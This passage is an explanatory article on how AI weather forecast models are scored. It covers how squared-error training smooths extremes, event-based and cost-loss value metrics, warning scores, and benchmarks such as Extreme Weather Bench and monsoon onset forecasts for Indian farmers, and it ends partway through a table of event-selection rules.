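# Impact-based verification of AI weather models: choosing metrics for the consequences of extreme events

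## How AI weather forecasts are scored, and what average error hides

Impact-based verification judges weather forecasts by how well they predict what people need to know in dangerous weather, such as where a hurricane will come ashore or how hot the nights will stay during a heat wave. Verification means comparing a forecast with the weather that followed, and meteorologists have studied it since at least 1884. They usually score a global model by its average error over the whole planet and many months of forecasts. Since 2022, AI weather models, which learn from past weather data to predict the next state of the atmosphere, have caught up with the older physics-based models on those averages and often overtaken them. Weather services in Europe and North America now run AI models every day. But the average score gives little information about how well the models do on the few days when a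 forecast can save lives.

### How the two kinds of model make a forecast

A physics-based model, or numerical weather prediction model, divides the atmosphere into a grid and steps the equations of fluid motion and heat forward in time. Many cloud and radiation processes are too fine for the grid, so modellers approximate them. The usual baseline for comparison is HRES, the single high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with grid points about 9 km apart. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that a fifteen-day run at that resolution takes around 50 minutes on 64 computers with 128 processor cores each.

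Both kinds of model need a starting state for the whole atmosphere, but instruments don't cover all of it. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how weather centres fill the gaps by data assimilation. They combine readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short earlier forecast to get a best estimate, called an analysis. ERA5 applies this method to past weather. ECMWF used the model version it was running in 2016 to assimilate decades of old observations, producing an hourly reconstruction of global weather from 1940 onward on a grid of roughly 30 km. Most AI weather models train on ERA5, and researchers often treat it as the truth when they score them. But ERA5 is still model output, and it is closer to reality for some variables than for others. Its rainfall in particular can differ a good deal from rain gauge measurements.

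ECMWF's own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), is a typical example. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model takes in the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago, then computes the state six hours ahead. That output becomes an input for the next six-hour step. A forecast with a lead time of ten days, meaning it is issued ten days before the moment it is for, takes forty steps, which one graphics processor completes in about two and a half minutes. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. ECMWF's experimental six-week version moves in 24-hour steps partly to limit this build-up (Snell, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*).

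The developers first train the network on ERA5 snapshots from 1979 to 2022, adjusting it over 260,000 rounds to reduce the squared difference between its six-hour forecast and the ERA5 values for that time. They then run it on its own output for up to three days and correct it against ECMWF's analyses from 2016 to 2022. They minimise a weighted sum of errors over many variables, with weights chosen by trial. After rescaling, geopotential (in effect, the height of a given pressure level) has a weight of 12 and total rainfall has a weight of 0.025.

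The network uses no equations of motion. Physics enters indirectly, through ERA5 and through the starting state, which still comes from the physics-based model. AI forecasts can therefore get worse when that model changes, as it did when ECMWF upgraded it in May 2026. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that in tests before the upgrade, near-surface temperature errors grew by up to 20% when the old AIFS started from the new analyses. The team had to retrain AIFS on trial output from the upgrade.

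A single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is, and small errors at the start grow because the atmosphere is chaotic. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread shows the uncertainty. The AI ensemble that ECMWF (2025) put into operation has 51 members with slight variations. If 20 of them predict heavy rain in a city, a forecaster can read that as a chance of about 40%, depending on how reliable the ensemble has been in the past.

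### What weather services run in late 2026

ECMWF runs a single-forecast AIFS and an ensemble AIFS four times a day, out to fifteen days, and upgraded both to version 2 on 12 May 2026. On the same date it dropped HRES as a separate product because it duplicated the unperturbed "control" member of the physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2026), though published comparisons still use the name. ECMWF has also stopped its daily runs of four outside models, GraphCast (Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather (Huawei), FourCastNet (Nvidia) and Aurora (Microsoft). Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, call these models increasingly out of date, but many published scores are for them.

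The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has run AIGFS, a retrained GraphCast, since December 2025, according to its *Change Log*. It also runs an AI ensemble, AIGEFS, and a "grand ensemble", HGEFS, which combines the AI members with those of the physics-based ensemble. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that AIGEFS has about one extra day of skill over the physics-based ensemble. Germany's weather service (DWD) started running its AI model, AICON, on 2 March 2026. DWD trained AICON on fifteen years of 13 km data from its own physics-based model, ICON, and its press release, *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026), describes AICON as a complement to ICON.

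Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) combines a physics-based model with an AI model, GEML. It nudges the physics-based model's large-scale pattern toward GEML's forecast, while the equations still produce the smaller features that matter for heavy rain and severe storms. The agency says it doesn't use the AI forecast directly because that forecast covers too few variables and smooths out fine detail.

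### The two average scores

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the standard measure of average error. For a forecast value $f_i$ and a reference value $o_i$ in each grid cell $i$,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i (f_i - o_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i}}$$

where $w_i$ is the area of the cell, since cells on a latitude–longitude grid shrink toward the poles. The result has the units of the variable, so an RMSE of 2 °C is a typical miss of about two degrees. Squaring makes large misses count for more than their share.

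Anomaly correlation measures something else: whether the forecast departs from normal in the right places. Writing $c_i$ for the climatology, the long-term average for that place and time of year,

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (f_i - c_i)(o_i - c_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i (f_i - c_i)^2 \, \sum_i w_i (o_i - c_i)^2}}$$

Anomaly correlation reaches 1 when the forecast and observed departures from climatology have the same pattern. Halving every forecast departure leaves the score unchanged, so a forecast with all its highs and lows at half strength can still score 1. The measure is best known for its use on the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, about 5.5 kilometres up, which shows the large-scale weather pattern clearly but is far above where people live.

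AI researchers inherited both scores from weather centres, and two benchmarks made them standard. Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020), in *WeatherBench*, packaged ERA5 for machine learning with simple metrics and baseline results, so that groups using different tests could compare their models. The early entries used coarse grids and were much less accurate than physics-based models. By 2023 Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were beating HRES on many measures, and WeatherBench 2 introduced finer grids, open code and a public website of results. It also added scores for ensembles, and its designers warned that no set of metrics fully describes a good forecast. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), whose *Extreme Weather Bench* tests models on individual high-impact events, complain that most evaluation of global AI models still relies on one or two scores, often RMSE or anomaly correlation,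 and that both favour smooth fields.

### Why squared error produces smooth weather

The preference for smoothness follows from a line of algebra. Suppose the outcome $Y$ is uncertain and the forecast has to be a single number $c$. The expected squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}(Y-c)^2 = \text{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}(Y)-c)^2$$

The forecast cannot change the first term, and the second is zero when $c$ is the average of the possible outcomes. A network trained to minimise squared error over decades of weather therefore tends toward the average of the weather that could plausibly follow from its starting state. If a narrow band of rain could fall in any of a dozen positions, the average is a wide band of drizzle, a state the atmosphere may never take.

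Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) quantify the effect in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*. If the true quantity has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the truth, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho$. This is smallest at $\sigma = \rho$. At a correlation of 0.5, the lowest possible error is 0.75, reached when the forecast's swings are half as large as the real ones. A forecast with the same correlation but realistic swings has an error of 1, no better than predicting the long-term average every day.

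Small features are harder to predict than large ones, and both get harder to predict with lead time, so forecasts lose fine detail first and lose more of it the further ahead they run. GraphCast has a grid spacing of a quarter of a degree (under 30 km), but Subich and colleagues measured its effective resolution, the scale below which its forecasts contain markedly too little variation, at 1,250 km. Three and a half days ahead, GraphCast underestimated the strength of winter storm Eunice in February 2022. Rain forecasts have the same problem. Over Europe in 2023, an earlier version of AIFS predicted falls under 1 mm too often and falls over 10 mm too rarely. Moldovan and colleagues suggest that smoothing and a coarser grid than the physics-based model's both contribute to the missing heavy rain.

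The smoothing comes from the training target, and changing the target removes much of it. Subich's team split the squared error into one part for the wrong amount of variation at each scale and another for variation in the wrong place, so that damping a feature no longer improves the score. Briefly retraining GraphCast with this loss sharpened its effective resolution to 160 km and improved its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds. NOAA made a similar change in AIGFS and reports that the model's hurricane intensity forecasts are now comparable to those of the agency's physics-based model. Ensemble models can also avoid the smoothing, because developers can train them on a score for the whole set of forecasts, so no single member has to represent the average.

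Blurring may not be the only reason AI models score better on RMSE. GraphCast kept its advantage over physics-based forecasts when its developers compared them under optimal blurring. But the size of a lead in RMSE is hard to interpret when one model is smoother than the other, and more realistic forecasts may not improve a model's score. The second version of AIFS produces less smooth fields and more realistic vertical air motion, but Clare and colleagues note that these improvements "did not translate directly into better verification scores".

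### Hits, misses and a storm in the wrong cell

Warnings are yes-or-no decisions, so forecasters evaluate them by counting events. They choose a threshold, say 15 mm of rain in a day, and sort every place and time into a contingency table. A hit is an event that was forecast and happened, a miss is one that happened but was not forecast, and a false alarm is one that was forecast but did not happen. The remaining cases, where no event was forecast and none happened, are correct negatives.

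The critical success index (CSI) is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. It leaves out correct negatives because a model that never predicts hail is right on nearly every day of the year. The false alarm ratio is false alarms divided by all predicted events. For areas on a map, the CSI is also called intersection over union, which is the area where forecast and observation overlap divided by the area that either of them covers. The CSI is a severe measure, because if the forecast and observed regions each cover 100 cells and share 50, their union is 150 cells and the CSI is only one third, while the false alarm ratio is one half.

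Now take ten grid cells in which 20 mm of rain falls on one and the others stay dry, and compare three forecasts.

| Forecast | RMSE | CSI at 15 mm | CSI at 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm, one cell away from the real storm | 8.9 mm | 0 | 0 |
| No rain anywhere | 6.3 mm | 0 | 0 |
| 10 mm in the right cell and 10 mm in the next | 4.5 mm | 0 | 0.5 |

The displaced storm has two errors of 20 mm, so its mean squared error is (400 + 400)/10 = 80 and its RMSE is 8.9 mm. The dry forecast has one 20 mm error, so its RMSE is 6.3 mm. The smear has two 10 mm errors, each of which counts a quarter as much as a 20 mm error after squaring, so its RMSE is 4.5 mm. The smear also has a higher anomaly correlation than the displaced storm, 0.71 compared with 0, when normal rainfall is taken as zero.

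Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The forecast with the right storm size and strength is penalized twice, once for the rain it put in the wrong cell and once for the rain missing from the right one, while a forecast with no storm is penalized only once. The same thing happens when the place is right but the hour is wrong. Counting events only partly solves the problem. At a 15 mm threshold, the smeared forecast scores no better on the CSI than the dry forecast because it has lost its peak, but the near miss gets no credit either.

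Whether the penalty is unfair depends on who is using the forecast. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, point out that scoring cell by cell may be the right test for someone who looks up one location on a phone, since a storm forecast in the next valley doesn't help them. But a meteorologist who sees an intense storm forecast somewhere in the district can allow for a 30 km error in its position and warn the whole area, so a displaced storm is far more useful to them than a blurred one.

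### A disaster in a global mean

Average error can also hide a severe regional miss, and sharper forecasts would not fix this. Suppose a model has a global temperature RMSE of 2 °C, and on one day it underpredicts temperatures in a heat wave by 8 °C over a million square kilometres, an area about the size of Egypt. That is a catastrophic forecast for everyone living there, but the area is only 0.2% of the Earth's surface, so the day's global RMSE rises from 2.00 to just 2.03 °C. If the miss lasts five days and the score covers a year, the annual RMSE rises by less than a thousandth of a degree. A small improvement over the largely uninhabited Southern Ocean could more than offset that increase when models are ranked.

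Averaging over a smaller region and a shorter period helps, but someone then has to choose the region, days and variable, and average error provides no basis for that choice.

### Good for what

The meteorologist Allan Murphy argued in 1993 that a forecast can be good in three senses, which McGovern and colleagues apply to AI models. Consistency means that the forecast agrees with the forecaster's own best judgement. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance of flooding but announces 80% to be on the safe side is inconsistent, even if the flood comes. Consistency has no formal definition for a single-valued model forecast, because a model has no private judgement, but a badly chosen score can still lead developers to produce forecasts that are exaggerated or too cautious. Quality is how well the forecast matches observations, and RMSE, anomaly correlation and the CSI each measure part of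 it. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

Quality and value usually rise together, but in the ten-cell example they do not. If the town under the storm has drains that overflow at 15 mm, the smeared forecast gives it no reason to act, even though that forecast has the best RMSE of the three. The forecast with the displaced storm has the worst RMSE, but a forecaster who saw it might well have sent out a warning.

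Meteorologists use "hazard" for the dangerous weather itself, such as heat, hail or storm winds, and "impact" for what it does to people and property, given who is exposed and how vulnerable they are. Twenty millimetres of rain is the same hazard on a moor as on a city underpass at rush hour, but the impacts are very different. Global AI weather models predict temperature, wind, pressure and rain, not flooded houses or hospital admissions. An impact-based metric therefore usually scores the forecast of the hazard, at the place, time or threshold on which a consequence or a protective decision depends.

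## From a consequence to a metric

Choosing that place, time or threshold means working backwards from the harm. The designer first identifies the harm, then the people who can do something about it and how much notice they need, then the weather quantity on which the harm or their action depends. The designer chooses a metric and a threshold last. Developers who start from whatever the model outputs can easily end up with a score that is irrelevant to anyone's decision.

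### Naming the harm, the person and the deadline

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2015), the United Nations' weather agency, describes two tropical cyclones from late 2013 that did great damage even though forecasters had predicted them well. The first, Fitow, dropped 156 mm of rain on Shanghai in 18 hours. The city's forecasters raised their rainfall alert to orange at 5:36 a.m. on 8 October and to red at 7:38, following rules that set each level by the amount of rain. But it was the first day of work and school after a national holiday, and the morning commute was well under way before many people knew how serious the flooding was. The public asked why the warnings had come so late.

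These alerts would have scored highly when compared with rain gauges, but a score designed for commuters would measure whether the forecast available the evening before, or at five in the morning at the latest, showed heavy rain during the rush hour.

Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines a month later and killed more than 6,000 people, many of them in the storm surge, the sea water that the wind drove ashore. The national weather agency had given accurate warnings of wind and rain. WMO thinks that more people would probably have evacuated, and sooner, if they had better understood the danger of the surge. Someone deciding whether to leave a house by the shore needed to know how high the water would come, so wind speed was the wrong quantity to score for that decision. WMO wants forecasters to move from predicting what the weather will be to predicting "what the weather will do".

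### The questions behind Extreme Weather Bench

McGovern and colleagues follow part of this procedure in Extreme Weather Bench (EWB). For each type of event, they write "driving questions" and choose metrics to answer them, preferring metrics that forecasters and government agencies already use. The table gives one question for each hazard. Mean absolute error, in the first row, is the average size of the forecast errors, regardless of direction.

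| Hazard | A driving question | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Heat waves | How large is the error on the warmest night? | Mean absolute error of the highest daily minimum temperature |
| Severe cold | How far ahead can the model predict a major cold spell? | Lead time |
| Severe thunderstorms | How precise is the predicted risk area? | CSI and false alarm ratio, against an area drawn from storm reports |
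| Atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of water vapour) | How far is the predicted river from the real one where it crosses land? | Distance between the centres of the two areas |
| Tropical cyclones | How wrong is the landfall, in place and in time? | Distance and hours between predicted and actual landfall |

During a heat wave, people who cannot cool down at night are more likely to die, so the temperature of the warmest night is more closely related to the harm than the average temperature over all hours.

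The team also used only metrics that can be calculated from almost any AI weather model's output without further modelling. This makes the benchmark easy to use but leaves EWB without a metric for storm surge or flooded streets. The questions also don't specify who would act or by when. EWB reports how many days ahead a model first predicts an event, but the value of an extra day depends on the decision. Going from one day's notice to two might let a hospital call in more staff, while going from nine to ten might change nothing.

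### Hazard, loss and decision

Impact-based metrics differ in how directly they measure consequences. A hazard metric measures the error in a weather quantity closely tied to harm, as EWB does with the warmest night. A loss metric converts the weather into deaths or damage. A decision metric measures how well people fare when they act on the forecast. Each type needs more information than the one before, and more of it comes from outside meteorology.

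A hazard metric needs only a forecast and an observation, so researchers can compute it almost anywhere. But it gives a 3 °C error the same weight over a crowded city as over empty farmland.

### Passing the weather through a damage function

A loss metric corrects this with a damage function, which gives the expected loss per person or per building for a given intensity of weather. When the loss is deaths, it is also called a mortality function. If $P_i$ is the number of people in grid cell $i$, $x_i$ is the weather there and $D$ is the damage function, then

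$$\text{loss} = \sum_i P_i \, D(x_i)$$

Exposure enters through $P_i$ and vulnerability through $D$. One way to build a score is to apply the same function to the forecast and the observed weather and compare the two losses. Suppose heat kills 2 people per million each day at 36 °C and 10 per million at 40 °C. If the forecast is 36 °C and the day reaches 40 °C, the same 4 °C error underestimates deaths by 40 in a city of five million and by 0.4 in a district of 50,000.

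This calculation treats deaths as a result of the weather alone, as if nobody acted on the forecast. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, measured the deaths caused by forecast errors. They combined records of all deaths in the continental United States from 2005 to 2017 with the National Weather Service's day-ahead temperature forecasts. They estimated how deaths over six days changed with the size and direction of the error, holding the actual temperature constant.

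On days with a forecast average above 30 °C, each degree by which the forecast was too cool added 0.073 deaths per 100,000 people, about 3% of the normal daily death rate of 2.245. Forecasts that were too hot had no clear effect. Below freezing, the harmful errors were forecasts that were too warm, which added 0.013 deaths per 100,000 for each degree. The team calculates that halving the typical forecast error would save 2,200 American lives a year.

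People seem to change their plans when the forecast changes. On hot days with the same actual temperature, a forecast one degree higher was associated with 40 minutes less leisure and slightly more household electricity use. Official heat warnings did not explain the effect on deaths.

These results matter for the choice of metric because RMSE and mean absolute error both ignore whether a forecast is too hot or too cool. If two models are each wrong by one degree on a hot day in a region of ten million people, one too cool and the other too hot, they get the same score on both metrics. But the estimates imply about seven extra deaths for the forecast that is too cool and close to none for the one that is too hot.

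Turning the estimates directly into a training target would be a mistake. A model built to minimise these deaths would exaggerate every hot day, and people would soon learn to discount its forecasts. Shrader and colleagues measured unexpected errors in forecasts that had almost no overall bias, so their results may not carry over to a model that is biased by design. The hot-day estimate is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.029, and the curvature on hot days was no longer statistically significant when the team fitted a different type of curve. The estimate comes from one-day-ahead forecasts in one rich country, so using it to score a ten-day forecast for Karachi would be guesswork.

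### The value of a decision

The simplest decision metric assumes one user and one kind of event. Protection costs $C$ each time the user takes it, whether or not the event occurs. If the event occurs and the user is unprotected, it costs $L$, which is more than $C$. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this cost-loss model to the early twentieth century and uses it to define a score called relative economic value.

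Consider $n$ days with $h$ hits, $f$ false alarms and $m$ misses. The user protects on every hit and every false alarm and suffers the loss on every miss, so following the forecast costs

$$E_{\text{forecast}} = (h+f)\,C + m\,L$$

Someone who knows only how often the event happens can protect every day or never, and will choose whichever is cheaper:

$$E_{\text{none}} = \min\big(nC,\ (h+m)L\big)$$

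With a perfect forecast the user would protect only on the days of the events, at a cost of $E_{\text{perfect}} = (h+m)\,C$. Relative economic value is the share of the possible saving that the real forecast delivers:

$$V = \frac{E_{\text{none}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{none}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. A score of 0 means the user would do equally well without a forecast, and a negative score means the forecast makes them worse off. Multiplying $C$ and $L$ by the same amount leaves $V$ unchanged, so only their ratio $C/L$ matters.

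Suppose 10 events occur in 100 days, and each unprotected event causes a loss of 100. Model A has 9 hits, 1 miss and 20 false alarms. Model B has 6 hits, 4 misses and 2 false alarms. B has a much better CSI, at 6/12 = 0.50 compared with 9/30 = 0.30 for A. The table gives the total cost to a user over the 100 days.

| Cost of protecting once | Following A | Following B | Best choice without a forecast | Perfect forecast |
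|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129 | 408 | 100 (always protect) | 10 |
| 10 | 390 | 480 | 1,000 (always or never) | 100 |
| 50 | 1,550 | 800 | 1,000 (never protect) | 500 |

When protection costs 10, A is the better model, with a value of 0.68 against 0.58 for B. When protection costs 50, B has a value of 0.40 and A has a value of −1.1, so A's user would save money by ignoring it. When protection costs 1, the user should protect every day, whatever the models forecast.

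A user who follows A instead of B avoids three more losses, worth 300 in total, but pays for protection on 21 more days. The two models therefore cost the user the same when a day of protection costs 300/21, or about 14. A is cheaper to use when protection costs less than that, and B is cheaper when it costs more.

Most of the real ratios Richardson lists are low: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. With the counts above, all these users would pay less with A than with B, although A has the lower CSI. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced Google DeepMind's AI ensemble model, also focuses on ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 for severe weather because these are more typical in practice.

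For a given set of forecasts, value is highest for users whose $C/L$ equals the frequency of the event. This maximum equals the share of events that the model forecast minus the share of event-free days on which it gave a false alarm. For model A it is 9/10 − 20/90 = 0.68, as in the table. Because the maximum applies only to users with that ratio, researchers usually plot value against the full range of $C/L$.

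### Letting each user choose a threshold

If the chance of an event is $p$, doing nothing costs $pL$ on average and protecting costs $C$, so the user should protect when $p$ is greater than $C/L$. A yes-or-no forecast gives everyone the same cut-off, while an ensemble lets an orchard owner act at 5% and a builder at 50%. For forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain five days ahead, Richardson found that every type of user gained more from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble than from its single forecast. The single forecast had no value for users with $C/L$ below 0.2 or above 0.6.

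AI systems show the same pattern. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that, one day ahead, a single AI forecast of unusually high or low values had positive value only for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had positive value from 0.01 to 0.89.

Forecasts are harder to make useful for very cautious users, who act on small probabilities. An ensemble of 50 members cannot give a probability between zero and 2%, so when no member predicts the event, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.005 cannot identify the days that still carry a 1% risk. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that models had difficulty providing value at ratios below 0.01 for rain and wind. In Richardson's idealised calculations, rare events and low ratios can justify several hundred members,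 which take less computing to run with AI models than with physics-based ones.

The way researchers calculate value also affects the result. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which scores six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, tries every available probability threshold for each user and reports the highest value. That shows what a user could gain after learning how to read the forecast. *Probabilistic Transformers* uses the user's ratio as the threshold, which shows what a user gains by taking the probabilities at face value. The difference matters when a model is overconfident. If an ensemble gives 60% whenever the true chance is 30%, a user with a ratio of 0.4 who takes this at face value will protect when it isn't worth it, but the best-threshold method does not penalise the model for this.

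Richardson acknowledges that the cost-loss model assumes users can put numbers on their costs and losses and care only about the long-run average. A family that could lose its only house in one storm would reasonably pay more for protection than its long-run average loss.

### Scoring public warnings

A weather service has to issue one warning to people whose ratios all differ. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) proposes that the service decide openly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and score its warnings accordingly. The method, FIRM (Fixed Risk Multicategorical), uses a risk parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A miss incurs a penalty of $\alpha$ and a false alarm a penalty of $1-\alpha$, each multiplied by a weight for the warning level. Forecasters get the best expected score by warning whenever the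 probability exceeds $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and the service should warn when the probability exceeds 25%.

FIRM is closely related to the cost-loss model. A false alarm costs $C$ more than a perfect forecast, and a miss costs $L-C$ more, because a user with a perfect forecast would still have paid $C$ for protection. FIRM gives exactly these penalties when $\alpha = 1 - C/L$ and the weight is $L$. In the example where protection costs 10, the total extra cost is 20 × 10 + 1 × 90 = 290 for model A and 2 × 10 + 4 × 90 = 380 for model B.

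Taggart and colleagues tested the score on two years of daily rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, with warning levels at 50 mm and 100 mm and four times the weight on the higher level. An automated system and the official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand, scored almost equally, but they failed in different ways. The automated system gave no warning in 37 of the 114 cases with more than 100 mm, compared with 13 for the official forecasts. The official forecasts gave warnings 531 times when less than 50 mm fell, and the automated system 205 times. Which serves the public better depends on $\alpha$.

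Common scores also imply an answer to this question. A forecaster who wants the highest CSI should warn when the probability exceeds $h/(2h+m+f)$, using the counts so far. That threshold is 23% with model A's record and 33% with model B's, so it depends on the forecaster's past performance and not on the public's costs. The Gerrity score, a popular choice for warnings with several levels, has a worse problem. For a yes-or-no warning, the best strategy under this score is to warn whenever the probability is above the event's normal frequency. If an event happens on 1% of days, that means warning at a 2% chance.

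Fixed targets can also create bad incentives. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, where Taggart and colleagues work, aims to catch at least 70% of dangerous fire-weather events with a false alarm ratio of no more than 40%. If, late in the year, the bureau had caught more than enough events but raised too many false alarms, its forecasters could meet the target by warning only when they were nearly certain, and residents would get fewer warnings as a result.

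Choosing $\alpha$ in FIRM still takes judgement. Too many false alarms may reduce trust, and the right value depends on what the community will tolerate. Where nobody can quantify the consequences of errors at each warning level, Taggart and colleagues suggest weighting each level by how rare it is.

### Forecasts for 38 million farmers

Sometimes the forecaster cannot choose one threshold for everybody. Indian farmers who plant at the first rains can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. A farmer with irrigation or a relative with a job in town can take more risk than a farmer without savings. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) bases its test of AI models on the decision of when to plant.

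To define the start of the monsoon in a way that mattered for planting, they began with an agricultural definition, which puts onset at the first five-day wet spell with a typical amount of rain for the place, provided that no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. Checking for the dry spell would require a forecast that extends a month beyond onset, so they replaced that condition with a rule based on the usual date when the monsoon reaches Kerala, in the far south. They scored the error in days, the missed onsets and the false alarms, because a farmer could lose the crop if the predicted onset is much too early. They also started forecasts on fixed dates twice a week from May onward, because starting them just before known onsets would have hidden many false alarms.

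Most of the six AI models were more accurate than the average historical date up to 15 days ahead, typically by about two days in the main monsoon region. None was best on every measure in every region. FuXi did well on some measures but in some summers predicted no onset at all. GraphCast lacked skill several weeks ahead, and GenCast was too slow to test over many past years. The team chose AIFS and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines equations of motion with a neural network. India's agriculture ministry used forecasts based on these two models in a 2025 programme that reached 38 million farmers.

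However, a historical average was too weak a baseline, because farmers can see whether the rain has arrived. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, give the example of an area around 18°N where the monsoon has not begun by 26 June. Based on past dates alone, the chance of onset in the next week is 9%, but it rises to 42% once the calculation accounts for the monsoon not having started yet. A forecast of 30% would look informative compared with 9%, but it would mislead a farmer who had already worked out that the chance was 42%.

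Judged against this tougher baseline, forecasts from the AI models alone were not good enough to send out more than a week ahead. The programme therefore blended the two AI models with the statistical model of what farmers already know, and the blend beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead. Farmers received probabilities, so each could decide how much risk to take.

Aitken and colleagues also argue against judging such forecasts by one season's harvest. A farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year. If the rains are good, the harvest is smaller, but the farmer may still have made a good decision. Aitken and colleagues propose measuring whether farmers who understand the forecast change what they do. This is a useful test of whether the forecast matters to farmers, but it depends on the forecast being reliable, because people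 also change their plans in response to bad information.

### Whether Extreme Weather Bench measures value

McGovern and colleagues describe EWB as a test of consistency and quality, which fits better than their statement elsewhere in the paper that it "measures value by providing impact-based metrics for each event category". The metrics don't include population, losses or decisions. If everyone in a heat wave's path had left the week before, the forecast would be worth far less, but EWB's temperature errors would be the same. Most of the AI forecasts that EWB scores were also made after the events, so nobody could have acted on them.

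Consequences also influence which events EWB includes and the data it uses to score them. The team picked many of its American cases from a list of billion-dollar disasters, and all its cyclones reach land. Its thunderstorm scores use reports from people, so they partly reflect where people live, though the team treats this as a bias to correct. EWB therefore measures the quality of forecasts for events that hurt people, using quantities that are likely to affect the forecasts' value. This is an advance on a global average, but it cannot show that one model would save more lives or money than another.

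There are good reasons to score forecasts of the hazard rather than its consequences. McGovern and colleagues found no comprehensive free archive of high-impact weather outside the United States, and one of them collected the Australian storm reports by hand from news and social media. A good forecast can also change the loss record, because few people die in a storm if everyone flees it. A loss score also mixes the weather model's errors with those of the population map and the damage function, so a developer cannot easily tell what to fix. WMO calls forecasting actual impacts "a highly sophisticated exercise" and expects that in many countries civil protection agencies will do it.

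A metric that ignores the consequences of errors is not neutral. Mean absolute error, for example, gives a forecast that is too cool on a hot day the same weight as one that is too warm by the same amount, although the cool error can be deadly. A curve of relative economic value covers every cost-loss ratio and needs no loss data, so differences between users are a weak objection to decision metrics.

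EWB's present cases are not enough to draw that curve, because value depends on how often an event happens and a collection of disasters greatly overrepresents such events. The curve also requires the event's real frequency and the rate of false alarms over a long, continuous run of ordinary days. Combined with the hit rate, these would show which users would be better off with which model.

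## Choosing the events and the observations to score against

Which disasters a benchmark includes depends on who chooses them and where they look. EWB was the idea of Amy McGovern, who studies AI and meteorology at the University of Oklahoma and advises Brightband, an AI weather company in San Francisco. Her co-authors work at Brightband, NOAA, ECMWF, Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, The Weather Company and two other American universities. ECMWF makes both HRES and AIFS, which EWB compares with other developers' models. However, the code and the case list are public, so outsiders can check the comparison.

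McGovern and colleagues list 329 cases from 2020 to 2024: 115 days of severe thunderstorms, 98 tropical cyclones, 56 atmospheric rivers, 46 heat waves and 14 severe cold spells. For American cases, they searched NOAA's Storm Events Database, the list of billion-dollar disasters, and public lists such as Wikipedia's. For the rest of the world, they combined ECMWF's Severe Event Catalogue, WMO records, news reports, research papers and suggestions from collaborators. They included both weak and strong cyclones, and added some ordinary days to catch models that over-forecast. They first included the rare cyclones that form over the Mediterranean, but had to drop them because the standard archive of cyclone tracks omits them.

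McGovern and colleagues ran the AI models AIFS-Single 1.0, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on past dates. They started every run from ECMWF's analysis, so differences between these three models' forecasts don't come from different starting data. They took a fourth model's forecasts, those of FourCastNet v2, from an archive at Colorado State University, and used HRES as the baseline.

All four AI models are now old. ECMWF replaced AIFS-Single 1.0 in August 2025 to correct a rainfall problem, and moved to version 2 in May 2026, the month the EWB paper appeared. The published results omit NOAA's AIGFS, Germany's AICON, Microsoft's Aurora, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3, the Chinese model FengWu, and Google's WeatherNext 2 and 3. They include no AI ensembles because the first release of EWB scores only single forecasts. In *Building Trust in AI models for Extreme Weather*, McGovern (2025) said Brightband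 was considering a public archive of forecasts from newer models, including FourCastNet 3, GenCast and the AIFS ensemble. Until someone runs newer models through EWB, its rankings are a poor guide to which forecast to use today.

### Letting a rule choose

Instead of picking cases by hand, researchers can write a rule and keep every event it finds. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 820 events from 2022 to 2025 chosen this way, using selection code that does not use forecasts.

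| Event | Rule | Events | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Daily maximum of a "feels like" temperature in the top 5% for that place and date, for at least 3 days over at least 1,600 grid cells | 314 | 2,198 |
| Cold | Daily minimum in the bottom 5%, with the same duration and size | 106 | 742 |
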